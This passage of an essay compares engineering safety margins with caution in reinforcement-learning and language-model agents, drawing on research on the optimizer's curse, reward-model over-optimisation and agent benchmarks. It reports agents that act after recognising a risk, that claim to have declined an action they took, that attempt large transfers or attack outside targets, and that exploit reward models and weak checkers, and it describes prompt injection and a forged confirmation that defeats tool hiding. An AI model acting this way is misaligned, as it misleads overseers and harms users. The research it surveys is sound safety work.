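The four parameters set how cautious an agent is. Another approach measures how much room for error it has at each moment. In the video game Pong, a wrong move can lose the point when the ball is close to the paddle but hardly matters when the ball is far away. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) defines the safety margin as the number of random actions the agent could take in a row before its expected loss of reward exceeds a set tolerance.

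Measuring directly how much a choice matters is slow, because a computer has to replay the game from the same moment many times with different random actions and compare the results with what the agent would normally have achieved. Grushin and colleagues therefore do this in advance and link the results to a signal that the agent can produce instantly. The signal is the gap between the agent's best and worst actions, and a large gap suggests that the choice matters. The gap is measured in estimated value for one kind of agent and in log probability for another.

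The link between the signal and the true loss is noisy, so the researchers build in a reserve. Using data from 1,000 games for each agent, they found the loss that random actions stay below 95 per cent of the time at each signal strength, and calculated the margin from that loss. On data they had kept aside, limits set this way held in at least 93 per cent of cases for every agent and number of random actions. A poor signal therefore leads mostly to margins that are too small, much as a design code assumes a low strength for a poorly tested material.

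*Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, a short earlier paper by Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023), reports that margins shrank before the agent lost its ship in the shooting game Beamrider. With a tolerance of one unit of reward, an agent trained with the A3C algorithm had an average margin of 9.2 random actions over a whole game, but only 2.5 one step before losing its ship. For an agent trained with the APE-X algorithm, the corresponding margins were 4.7 and 2.0.

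For the A3C agent, 47 per cent of losses happened at moments when the margin was among the smallest 5 per cent. For the APE-X agent, the share was 22 per cent, more than four times what chance would give. Grushin and colleagues conclude that a person who supervised only those moments could potentially prevent almost half of the A3C agent's losses. This is optimistic, because the figures describe the last step before the loss, and a step in such a game lasts a fraction of a second. Nobody tested whether a person could have intervened in time.

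A margin in random actions also measures only how much random error the agent can tolerate. Random mistakes partly cancel out, whereas an agent with a wrong belief may make the same mistake at every step. The definition compares random actions with what the agent would have done anyway. If the agent is about to steer its ship into an enemy, random actions can't make things much worse, so the true loss from them is small and the margin is large. The instant signal still tended to warn of danger in such cases, probably because it had learned from similar moments in which the agent played well. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the definition and suggest looking for a better one.

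Their method responds to the stakes, whereas k × error can be large just because the agent has little experience somewhere, even if not much can go wrong there. The margin in random actions is small wherever a mistake would do serious harm, even if the agent has been there thousands of times. The warehouse corridor needs caution both because the agent has little experience there and because a mistake could do serious harm. But a designer could hardly measure the corridor's margin by letting a real robot act at random near people, so this method needs a realistic simulator.

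### Caution that adapts to the data

A more recent method for offline learning, presented in *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026), adjusts caution to how well the records cover each state. It starts from an established method called IQL, which estimates what a state is worth. IQL uses the same setting in every state to determine how much weight the estimate gives to the better outcomes in the records. A higher setting makes the estimate more optimistic, and a lower one makes it more cautious. Upadhyay argues that one setting can be too cautious where records are plentiful and too optimistic where they are scarce.

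UNIQ trains several networks to estimate the value of each state and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. It compares this disagreement with a threshold calculated from records it did not train on. It uses an optimistic setting where the disagreement is far below the threshold and a cautious one where it is far above. The threshold's statistical guarantee covers the average prediction error over the whole data set, but not the error in any particular state.

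Upadhyay tested UNIQ on nine sets of records from three simulated walking and running robots. On the usual scale, random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Method | How it sets its caution | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | One setting for all states | 81.6 |
| UNIQ | Adapts to each state | 85.2 |
| EDAC | Large group of networks | 92.9 |

UNIQ scored higher than IQL on all nine sets, by 0.1 to 8.1 points. The gains were smallest for the HalfCheetah robot. Upadhyay thinks this is because its records cover the states more evenly, so adapting the caution helps less. Local margins for dikes and building sites followed the same pattern. EDAC still did considerably better, although Upadhyay estimates that it needs about ten times as much memory.

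The evidence for UNIQ is thin. Its scores are averages over only three training runs per task, and the other methods' scores come from earlier publications. Upadhyay also tested versions of the method with parts removed, but used only a single run on four of the nine datasets. In that run, the full method averaged 59.4 and a version with a fixed setting averaged 49.1, which supports adapting to each state. But on one dataset from the one-legged Hopper robot, the full method scored 59.3 in this experiment and 101.6 in the main results. If the single run was one of the three, the other two would have to average about 123, more than any method scored on any task. The two experiments probably used different training or scoring procedures, so the main comparison with IQL may be too favourable to UNIQ.

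UNIQ has a second, less local source of caution. When it estimates the value of what comes next, it subtracts k times the networks' disagreement, and Upadhyay had to choose k separately for each task. On the same Hopper records, raising k from 0 to 1 lowered the score from 58.1 to 13.7. On a set of records from the two-legged Walker robot, the same change lowered it only from 82.5 to 77.4.

The likely reason is that disagreement between networks has no fixed meaning. Engineers divide by a measured standard deviation, so a β of 3.8 implies the same failure probability for a steel roof as for a timber floor, if their assumptions hold. But Upadhyay notes that a disagreement of 0.5 may indicate high uncertainty in one task and low uncertainty in another. UNIQ's threshold corrects for this when UNIQ adapts the setting, but the penalty uses the raw disagreement, so the same k can be mild for one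 robot and crippling for another. Upadhyay says the next step is to learn a separate k for each state.

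## Why does an engineering margin not carry over to an agent that optimises and learns?

A separate k for each state might correct a margin that is too large for one robot and too small for another, but it wouldn't remove a more basic difference between agents and structures. An engineer's mistakes don't affect the load. If a calculation overstates the strength of one joint in a roof, the wind doesn't blow harder on that joint. But an agent that searches for the action with the highest estimated value is more likely to take an action whose value it has overestimated.

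### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and calculated its size. Suppose a warehouse robot compares several routes that are all truly worth 10 points. Its estimates are right on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the robot chose a route at random, the route's value would on average match its estimate. Instead, the robot chooses the route with the highest estimate, and that estimate is probably the highest because its error is large and positive.

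Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof that the effect doesn't depend on equal routes or normal errors. The chosen route's estimate is at least as high as the truly best route's, and its true value is no higher, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large. The best route's error averages zero, so the chosen route's error averages zero or more.

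How much more depends on the number of options. Ben-Haim reproduces Smith and Winkler's figure for ten options. The figures for 10,000 and a million come from *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014), a paper on the largest of many normal draws.

| Equally good options | Average overestimate of the chosen one, in standard deviations | Chance that it exceeds 3 |
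|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | over 99.9% |
| 1 million | 4.9 | over 99.9% |

If the designer subtracts a fixed margin of 3 standard deviations from every estimate, the true value of a single route falls below the adjusted estimate only about once in 740 cases. But when the robot picks the best-looking of about 500 routes, the average overestimate is as large as the margin. With 10,000 routes, the chosen route's adjusted estimate is still 0.85 points too high on average. The error grows because the robot compares more routes, even though the margin and the quality of the estimates stay the same.

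Engineers face a similar problem with chains, which break at their weakest link. If the strengths of 10,000 links follow a normal distribution, the weakest is on average 3.85 standard deviations below the mean. The robot's best route is also an extreme, but it is the highest of many values instead of the lowest. An engineer can count the links before setting the margin, and that number stays the same in service. But a faster computer or a better search method lets an agent compare more actions than its designer allowed for.

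The overestimate grows slowly. Going from 10,000 options to a million adds only one standard deviation, so a margin of five standard deviations would cover the average overestimate in both cases. A designer who knew the size of the search could set the margin from a table like this one. As with dikes, though, this depends on the errors having a thin tail. For errors that follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, DasGupta and colleagues show that the typical largest error grows in direct proportion to the number of options, so a hundred times as many options would need about a hundred times the margin.

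The overestimate is also largest when the options are equally good. If one option is clearly better than the rest, the agent usually picks it because it is better, so the overestimate is smaller. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error that had made this reduction look larger than it is. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the correction raises the average overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. For options two standard deviations apart, the correction raises it from 0.05 to 0.21, even though the agent finds the best option 92 per cent of the time.

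Errors that all the options share also reduce the effect. If the robot overrates its own speed, it overrates every route without favouring any one of them. The chosen route will still turn out worse than estimated when the shared error is positive, but choosing the highest estimate no longer adds to the shortfall.

### Correcting for the search

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat every estimate as noisy and pull it towards what the agent would have expected beforehand. Let m be the average true value of the options, t the standard deviation of those true values, and d the standard deviation of the errors. If both follow normal distributions, the corrected value is

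m + (estimate − m) × t² / (t² + d²)

Suppose 10,000 routes have true values that average 10, and that t and d are both 1. The highest estimate is then about 15.4 on average. The correction halves its distance from 10, giving 12.7, which is the chosen route's true value on average. The correction therefore removes the curse, however many routes are compared.

The overestimate comes back if the designer has the wrong numbers. If the formula uses a d of 0.5 but the real errors are twice as large, the corrected value is 14.4, which is 1.6 too high. Ben-Haim asks where a decision maker is supposed to get the distributions. Readers raised the same objection to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post that explains the remedy. An engineer can break some steel rods and measure the results, but when nobody has tried an action, the designer has to estimate both its value and the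 agent's uncertainty about it.

If every estimate is equally uncertain, the correction leaves the ranking of routes unchanged, just as a uniform margin does. The robot takes the same route with a more realistic forecast. The better forecast is useful if the robot uses it to decide whether to act at all, for instance when it may also stop and ask a person. A margin can change which route the robot takes only if it differs between routes.

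### Choosing where uncertainty is underestimated

A local margin can help a lot when the agent knows which estimates are unreliable. One reader of the LessWrong post gives an example with ten boxes of coins. The first box is labelled 50, and that label is exact. The other nine boxes each hold 45 coins, but their labels may be off by up to 19 in either direction, and the highest is 60. Someone who goes by the labels alone takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins. If they first subtract a margin from the unreliable labels, they take the first box and get 50.

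In that example the reader knew how unreliable each label was. Using the pessimism rule that subtracts k times the estimated error requires knowing this for every action, and the error estimates can also be wrong. An agent that searches for the highest pessimistic value therefore tends to pick actions whose value is overestimated or whose error is underestimated.

Suppose the robot compares 100 routes, all truly worth 10, with real errors of 1 and a k of 3. If it knows the size of its errors exactly, every route gets a margin of 3, and the pessimistic value of the route it chooses averages 9.5, safely below the true value. Now suppose it estimates the error as 0.5 for half of the routes and 2 for the other half.

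| Estimated error | Margin | Average of the highest pessimistic value in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (50 routes) | 1.5 | 10.75 |
| 2 (50 routes) | 6 | 6.25 |

The robot almost always chooses from the first group. Its pessimistic value is now 0.75 above the truth, so the local margin does worse than a uniform margin of 3 would. k would have to be 4.5 to bring the average back down to 10.

The errors for the robot's routes are the same size as those for the building sites with poor local estimates, a factor of two either way. Half the routes get too little margin, as half the sites did, but nearly all of the robot's choices come from that half. The rule of thumb for the sites was that local margins work better when cases differ by more than the error in judging them. That rule is therefore too generous for an agent that can choose its own cases.

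Subtracting a margin proportional to each estimate's noise can fail even when the noise levels are known exactly. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) studies a choice among boxes with hidden rewards and noisy estimates of those rewards. It proves that this rule can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best possible rule, and so can ignoring the noise. A simple threshold rule guarantees a constant share of the best reward if very large rewards are rare enough.

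Designers often estimate the error from how much several models disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this method for groups of AI judges that score a language model's answers. They split each judge's error into a part shared by all judges and a part specific to that judge. Averaging the scores reduces the individual parts but not the shared part, and disagreement between judges reflects only the individual parts.

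Five judges whose shared error has a standard deviation of 1, and whose individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, typically disagree by about 0.45, while their average score is off by about 1.02. A margin based on their disagreement would be less than half as large as intended, and adding judges would not fix this. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect the shared error from the judges' scores alone. Detecting it requires an outside check, such as a program that verifies the answers.

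They also show that if the error of the average score has thin tails and the agent picks the best of K answers, the average overestimate grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of K, apart from any constant offset. The growth is as slow as in the robot's case, but here it starts from an error that the margin may have missed.

### Evidence from reward models

Language models provide the best evidence that this happens in real systems. Developers often use a reward model to score each answer's predicted quality. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) that a standard reward model outputs a single number with no principled measure of its uncertainty, so designers who want a local margin have to build one from something else.

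In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers and the program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Raising N widens the search without changing either model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that performance can fall once N passes a threshold, and they observed this in tests. They also prove that, for any selection method, the loss compared with a better policy can reach a quarter of √(C × ε²), where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on ordinary answers and C measures how much more often the better policy gives its preferred answers than the original model does. If those answers are four times rarer in the original model, the unavoidable loss can double, even though the reward model is just as accurate on ordinary answers.

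Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the decline with up to 512 answers per question from a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They also tested a local margin, for which they trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. The network predicts poorly for unusual answers, so they subtracted from each answer's score a penalty that grew with the prediction error. They trained the network only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but also used it on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks.

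| Test | Selection by | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy with 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | Reward model minus penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| GSM8K | Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward model minus penalty | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| BigBench-Hard | Penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |

These results are worse than the optimizer's curse alone would predict. In the route example, the chosen route turned out worse than the robot had estimated, but comparing more routes never made its choice worse. Here the answers got worse as the search widened. The likely reason, which Yu and colleagues also give, is that the reward model makes its largest mistakes on unusual answers, and a wider search turns up more of those.

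On the school maths problems, the local margin removed most of the decline. On the unfamiliar tasks it only about halved the decline, from 15.6 to 7.5 percentage points, and ignoring the reward model worked better. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, accuracy with 512 answers was 72.5 per cent with a penalty weight of 0.2 and 81.0 per cent with a weight of 0.8. The main results come from one small language model and one reward model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems.

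*CriticHack* (2026) finds a related failure in Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robots. Robometer distinguishes success from failure well overall but sometimes accepts a robot that has handled the wrong object. Training a robot against these scores can increase both its successes and its wrong-object failures, so a developer who looked only at the success rate would see an improvement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes more generally that a reward model must be reliable on the outputs that optimisation will favour, as well as on the existing data.

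### Agents that developers replace within months

One less clear-cut difference between structures and agents is that design codes draw on long experience with similar structures. JCSS derived its target reliabilities from cost-benefit analyses of simple example structures, but it could also compare them with calibration studies and statistical observations. That comparison is useful because a steel beam built today fails in much the same ways as one built 50 years ago.

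AI developers replace their models much faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex dates from February 2026 and its GPT-6 Astra from September. The older model's record may be of little use in predicting how the new one behaves. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated runs, Astra attacked outside targets more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, so anyone who had set Astra's margin from Sol's record would have badly underestimated the attacks.

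One could reply that agents build up a record much faster than buildings do. To show with 95 per cent confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 100,000, an engineer needs about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. For an annual failure rate, that means 6,000 similar buildings standing for 50 years. An agent that makes 100,000 decisions a day makes 300,000 in three days.

This is a good reply for routine decisions. A designer can learn a lot about moving boxes along an aisle from three days of it, but in that time nobody may step out of a corridor. The service record of built structures also has gaps, since the Tacoma Narrows bridge collapsed despite a long line of successful predecessors. So the agent's missing service record is a difference of degree, which matters most for rare situations and for new models that behave unlike the old ones.

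### Learning and acting change the cases

An agent's decisions also affect which situations it meets next. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, give the example of a model that predicts disease. Doctors order tests and treatments based on its predictions, which changes the condition of later patients and therefore the data. An agent that learns from old records starts to act differently from the people or programs that produced them, and small early deviations can lead it further from the situations the records cover. Even the weakest condition that Yin and colleagues list for learning the best policy requires records of every situation and action that this policy would involve.

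Conditions also change for structures, as lorries get heavier, the sea rises and steel corrodes. Engineers reinspect the structures and recalculate the factors, as Nowak and Iatsko did for American bridges after about 40 years. This works because the changes are slow compared with the interval between checks. An agent's designer can also test more often, and can retrain the reward model on the agent's latest behaviour. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less.

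Retesting can even mislead. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studied a language model that had to solve school maths problems and put each answer in a box. A checker scored only whether the box was there. The checker ranked a fully successful answer above a failed one 92 per cent of the time before the language model was trained, but only 51 per cent afterwards, little better than chance.

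The checker still recognised missing boxes almost perfectly. The mix of failures had changed. Before training, 16 per cent of the failed answers had a proper box, and afterwards 96 per cent did, because the language model had learned to use boxes but still made mistakes in the maths. A program that looks for boxes can't tell a wrong answer in a box from a right one. The result follows from a weighted average:

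overall score = (1 − share) × score on missing boxes + share × score on other failures

The checker scores 0.997 on missing boxes and 0.507 on other failures, so its overall score is 0.92 when those other failures make up 16% of the total. When they make up 96%, the checker's skill with missing boxes has little effect on the overall score.

A developer who sees the score fall might retrain the checker on the model's newest answers, which contain almost no missing boxes. In an experiment with electrocardiogram data, Cieślak and Łubiński found that acting on the audit in this way could lead to more of the selected outputs breaking the rules the checker was supposed to enforce. Keeping enough of the old failures in the data prevented this.

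Engineers have long tested a wing by loading it to 1.5 times the largest expected load, rather than waiting for wings to break in service. Retesting can therefore handle an agent's changes if it is frequent enough and includes tests for failures the agent has stopped producing.

A larger margin at the start is not a reliable substitute. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training a model to stay closer to its reference behaviour can amplify reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward model, when the model keeps learning in use and meets answers unlike those in its training data. This goes against the common assumption that more conservative training makes such learning safer.

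### Copies that fail together

The Dutch calculations treated the dike areas as independent and found the best standard for each separately. But a developer may run thousands of copies of one model, and an input that misleads one will probably mislead the others.

Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, one copy fails about every ten days, and two or more fail on the same day about twice a year. If all the failures come from one shared flaw, the copies run without a failure, and so look safe, for 27 years on average before all 1,000 fail on the same day.

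Using different models helps less than one might hope. Afrin and Shihab cite recent work that finds correlated failures even across large model families. They also give a formula for how many independent judges a group is worth:

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. When ρ is 0.5, ten judges are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to 2.0.

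This difference matters less if the aim is to minimise expected damage. In both versions of the example, an average of 0.1 copies fail per day, so the best margin is the same if 1,000 failures at once do exactly 1,000 times the harm of one. For the same reason, the Dutch could calculate each area's standard separately even though one storm can flood several areas, as the 1953 storm did.

Correlation matters when joint failures do more harm than the same failures spread over time, for instance because there are too few people to repair the damage. The Dutch standards of 2017 address this by also taking account of the risk of many deaths at once, and aircraft manufacturers have to show that backup systems are independent. Once a developer has found a flaw in an agent, one correction can remove it from every copy, whereas engineers have to strengthen dikes one by one. But the developer has to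 find the flaw before it affects all the copies, and independent failures would have given an earlier warning.

### Harm without an agreed limit

Van Dantzig's formula requires an estimate of the damage. As that estimate grows without limit, the acceptable probability of failure shrinks towards zero, and no dike is high enough. Experts have no agreed upper limit on the harm from some things an advanced agent might do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

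Engineers do something similar when the consequences of failure are extreme. They stop using their standard targets and ask whether to build the structure at all. Most of an agent's decisions also have much less serious consequences. If a warehouse robot drops a box, for example, the harm is easy to price.

But a structure usually stays on one side of the boundary, and engineers know before they start whether they are designing a barn or a large dam. A general-purpose agent can sort invoices in the morning and have access to a power company's control system in the afternoon. Its designers can restore a limit by restricting what it can do. If an agent can pay out at most €5,000 a day, its payments can't lose more than that in a day, however wrong its estimates of their value are. The limit holds no matter how many options the agent searches.

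### Building behind the dike

People often change their behaviour in response to an engineer's margin, even if the wind does not. A dike makes the land behind it safer, so more people build there, and a flood that gets through destroys more. The American geographer Gilbert White drew attention to this pattern in the 1940s, and researchers now call it the levee effect.

Suppose a dike protects property worth €100 million and reduces the chance of a flood from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500 per year. Expected damage falls from €2 million to €200,000 a year. If people then build until the property is worth €1 billion, expected damage returns to €2 million a year. The new homes and businesses are a benefit, so the dike was not a waste. But a planner who counted only the original property would have underestimated the expected damage by a factor of ten.

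Almere, in one of the three Dutch regions that needed stricter flood standards, is an extreme case. Its land was a lake bed until engineers enclosed and drained it in the 1960s, so all the property there exists because of the dikes. The effect of dikes on building is harder to measure in places where people already lived, because much of the building there would probably have happened anyway as the economy grew.

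The levee effect shows that an engineering margin can remain adequate even when demand responds to it. With van Dantzig's figures, a tenfold increase in the property at risk justifies raising the dike by only 0.76 m, so the margin can keep up with the growth as long as somebody recalculates it. The levee effect may even involve a weak form of the optimizer's curse. If people choose where to live partly by the official flood risk, they will tend to favour areas where officials have underestimated it. The German banks were even closer to an optimising agent, because they lent more after they began using models that underestimated the risk.

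An agent responds much faster and more selectively. A city behind a dike takes decades to grow, which gives a government time to revise the standard. An agent can compare 10,000 actions before it takes one, so it may use up its margin before anyone can revise that margin. The designer therefore has to set the margin in advance for the widest search the agent will be able to run, and reset it whenever the agent gets more computing power.

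## Can an agent tell when the stakes are high?

A designer who sets an agent's margin in advance also has to decide which actions get a larger margin. An engineer chooses a building's consequence class once, before construction starts, but the stakes of an agent's work can change from one action to the next, often with nobody watching. An agent that is supposed to scale its own caution has to recognise the stakes of each action as it comes up, and pessimism based on estimated error doesn't do that.

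### Knowing about a risk and acting on it

Most of the evidence comes from language-model agents, in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, such as a program that sends an email or deletes a file. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether nine models recognise the same danger in three settings. They first collected 328 runs in which an agent had done something risky, using simulated tasks where another language model plays the part of the tools.

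In the knowledge test, the model read a short description of the situation and the action. For example, a user's disk was nearly full, and the agent deleted files without checking whether they were important. The model then judged whether this was risky. In the identification test, it answered the same question after reading the record of the run, with every instruction, tool call and result. In the execution test, it took the agent's place just before the risky step and continued the task. A language model rated the safety of what it did from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as a pass.

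| Test | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Over 98% for every model |
| Identification | 60.3 to 88.4%, average 78.2% |
| Execution | 4.8 to 25.6%, average 13.3% |

The knowledge score overstates what the models know. All 328 cases were risky, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100 per cent, and a description that mentions the missing check reveals most of the answer. The execution score makes the models look more dangerous than they are in ordinary use. The cases came from runs in which some agent had already gone wrong, so the score doesn't mean that these models ordinarily act dangerously 87 per cent of the time.

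Still, scoring probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 78 to 13 per cent, because the same models did much better with help. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised the average execution score of eight models from 14 to 45 per cent. The average rose to 69 per cent when Tang and colleagues used a separate check, in which the same model turned the run into an abstract description and criticised each proposed action before the agent could carry it out. The gap between identification and execution was no smaller in more capable models, or in DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason at length before it answers.

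Even the identification score is a problem for an agent that sets its own margin. Suppose an agent fails in 1 of 100 dangerous actions when it takes ordinary care, and in 1 of 100,000 when it takes special care. If it recognises every dangerous action, special care makes failures 1,000 times rarer. If it recognises only 78 per cent of them, failures become only about 4.5 times rarer. Nearly all the remaining failures come from the actions it missed, so a larger margin for those it recognises would barely reduce the total.

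### Why the judgement may not control the action

In *SAYS BLOCK, STILL ACTS*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside three mid-sized models from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. Each scenario offered the model a tool call that would work but violated the stated policy, for instance because an approval was missing. In some cases, a model correctly judged that the call should be blocked but still preferred it when choosing its next action.

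Information about the danger was still present in the models' internal activity when they chose, which counts against one possible explanation, that it had faded by then. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe cases using a model's internal activity while it was judging, then applied the classifier, unchanged, to the model's activity while it was choosing. At the best layer of each model, the classifier ranked a safe and an unsafe case correctly 76 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

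The other explanation is that the information has little influence on the choice. Chen and colleagues altered the model's internal activity in a direction that reliably pushed its judgement towards "block". This shifted its preference among actions only 1.0 to 3.6 per cent as much as a same-sized alteration designed to change the action directly. They also had each model give its judgement and choose its action in a single run. When they held the written verdict at "block" and strengthened the judgement behind it, this affected the later choice no more reliably than a random alteration did.

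The written verdict may matter more than the internal state. In the Mistral model, replacing the internal state had almost no effect on the action as long as the verdict stayed the same, but a large effect when the verdict changed. This could be one reason the separate check in Tang and colleagues' experiment worked, since it gave the agent a written objection. Chen and colleagues measured how strongly the models preferred each action in a simulated workspace, so it isn't clear how far the result applies to larger models doing long tasks.

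Engineering codes don't have this problem, because a building's class raises or lowers its design load regardless of how safe the engineer thinks the building is. A designer can similarly make an agent's judgement binding by having ordinary software block any action that a separate check has rejected.

### Declining at the right moment

Tests that contain only risky cases can't show whether an agent's caution is well placed, because a check that rejected every action would pass them. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is sound. The other is almost identical, but with one change that means the agent should decline or ask a question. For example, two records may disagree about which version of a document is approved. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or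 always refuses scores zero.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of the pairs right, and the average was 45.7 per cent. The models handled 80.6 per cent of the sound tasks correctly, but only 59.1 per cent of those they should have declined. Within each model, success at one task in a pair didn't make success at the other more likely, so better problem-solving alone may not produce better restraint.

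Liu and colleagues also compared tasks that change something, such as sending a message or deleting a file, with tasks that only retrieve information. The agents correctly declined 58.5 per cent of the first kind and 61.8 per cent of the second, so they were no more careful when a task would change something. This is only weak evidence that they ignore the stakes, because creating a harmless draft also counts as a change.

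When the request itself showed that an action could do disproportionate harm, the models got 36 per cent of the pairs right on average, ranging from 6.7 to 53.3 per cent. Some of these failures were on the sound task. When a model handled the sound task correctly, it declined the dangerous version 52 per cent of the time, slightly below the average of 57 per cent for all categories. These results show no sign that higher stakes made the agents more cautious, as they should have. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model tried each task once, so the scores of individual models are rough.

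An agent also has to recognise the need for caution before it acts. In one task, a user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models noticed the contradiction only after cancelling the flight. In 2.6 per cent of the runs that called for restraint, an agent acted and then claimed to have declined. For GPT-5.1, the figure was about 10 per cent on tasks that change something.

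Many agents had the relevant information and went ahead anyway. When the problem became visible only during the task, 74 per cent of the failures happened after the agent had seen it in a tool's output. Three models tried to transfer $5 million in a simulated bank and failed only because the account balance was too low.

### Labels that people assign in advance

If agents are unreliable at recognising stakes, people could assign the classes beforehand, as they do for buildings. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts each use of an agent into one of four tiers, from searching for information to healthcare and critical infrastructure. It warns that developers sometimes reuse low-tier safeguards in a higher tier. But a single tier fits badly when an agent does both harmless and dangerous work, so other researchers assign a class to each tool instead.

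*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) labels tools as low, medium or high risk. Reading an email is low, moving a file is medium, and sending an email, deleting a file or transferring money is high. Two people assigned the labels separately, using written criteria about whether an action can be undone, is visible to outsiders or transfers anything of value. When they disagreed, the tool got the higher label. Labeling a tool too high adds an extra confirmation, while labeling it too low could expose a dangerous tool.

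Software then hides each medium- or high-risk tool from the agent until a trusted step has authorised its use. An agent answering an email can't see the tool for sending until the recipient has been confirmed, and an agent only summarising the email never sees that tool. Hiding tools also protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads.

Iyer and Babu tested risk labels on seven language models, each facing 240 attempted injections. They compared the labels with a filter that shows only the tools needed for the next step but ignores risk. Every model made the dangerous call in 25 per cent of the trials with that filter and in none with risk labels. With the labels, the models still completed every task that legitimately required a high-risk tool.

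These round numbers follow from the benchmark's design. A quarter of its tasks contained a dangerous shortcut that the simpler filter exposed, and the zero arises because an agent can't call a tool that the software has hidden. This result is still useful because it doesn't depend on the agent recognising anything. However, the protection requires genuine authorisation, and it collapsed when Iyer and Babu let the injected text forge a confirmation.

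Their method also has a weight on risk, which resembles a conservatism parameter and which the planner uses to compare routes to a goal. When the weight was too low, the planner chose the shortcut, the software blocked it and the task failed. This happened in half of the tasks that required authorisation with a weight of 0.5, and in none with a weight of 2. More cautious planning therefore led to more completed tasks, at least on a benchmark where a safe route always existed.

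*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a hand-written list of which actions can be undone and what undoes them. An action with an exact inverse scores close to 1, and an irreversible one scores 0. An action that can be reversed only at a loss, such as a cancellation fee, scores in between. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If that score is below 0.8, the software blocks the action.

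The list was tested with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points, but the two stronger ones lost 0.07 and 0.12. On the shop tasks, the stronger models lost more than 0.2 points, which roughly halved their scores.

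A likely reason is that customers often want things that can't be undone. Blocking irreversible actions helps a weak agent on balance because it makes so many mistakes, but it mostly stops a strong agent from doing its job. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the list prevented. Reversibility is also only a rough guide to an action's stakes. Sending a birthday greeting is low-stakes even though it can't be undone, while cutting the power to a ventilator can kill the patient even if the power is restored a minute later.

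Labels can go out of date too. Boeing extended MCAS on the 737 MAX but left its risk class unchanged. And someone has to label every new tool before an agent can use it.

### Harmless steps that add up to harm

A deeper problem with labelling single tools, as Iyer and Babu acknowledge, is that a tool that is harmless alone can be dangerous in combination with others. Suppose an agent reads a confidential salary list, writes a summary of it and saves the summary in a folder. Each step might deserve a low-risk label, but if everyone in the company can open the folder, the agent has made the salaries available to all of them.

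There are too many combinations of tools for people to label each one. A registry of 100 tools, the size Iyer and Babu used, needs 100 labels for individual tools, but it has 9,900 ordered pairs of different tools and 970,200 ordered triples. The danger may also depend on the contents of a file, which a tool's label can't include.

Scoring a sequence by its least reversible step doesn't help either. If the agent can delete the summary, every step is reversible, so the whole sequence gets a good score. But colleagues who have already read the summary still know what was in it.

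Some combinations of actions are easier to control. For example, a daily limit on total payments covers many small payments that individually need no approval. Designers can also track where information comes from and keep anything derived from a confidential file inside a restricted area. Both methods work only if somebody has anticipated the kind of harm, much as engineers can check only the failure modes they know about.

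### The misconfigured tests of 2026

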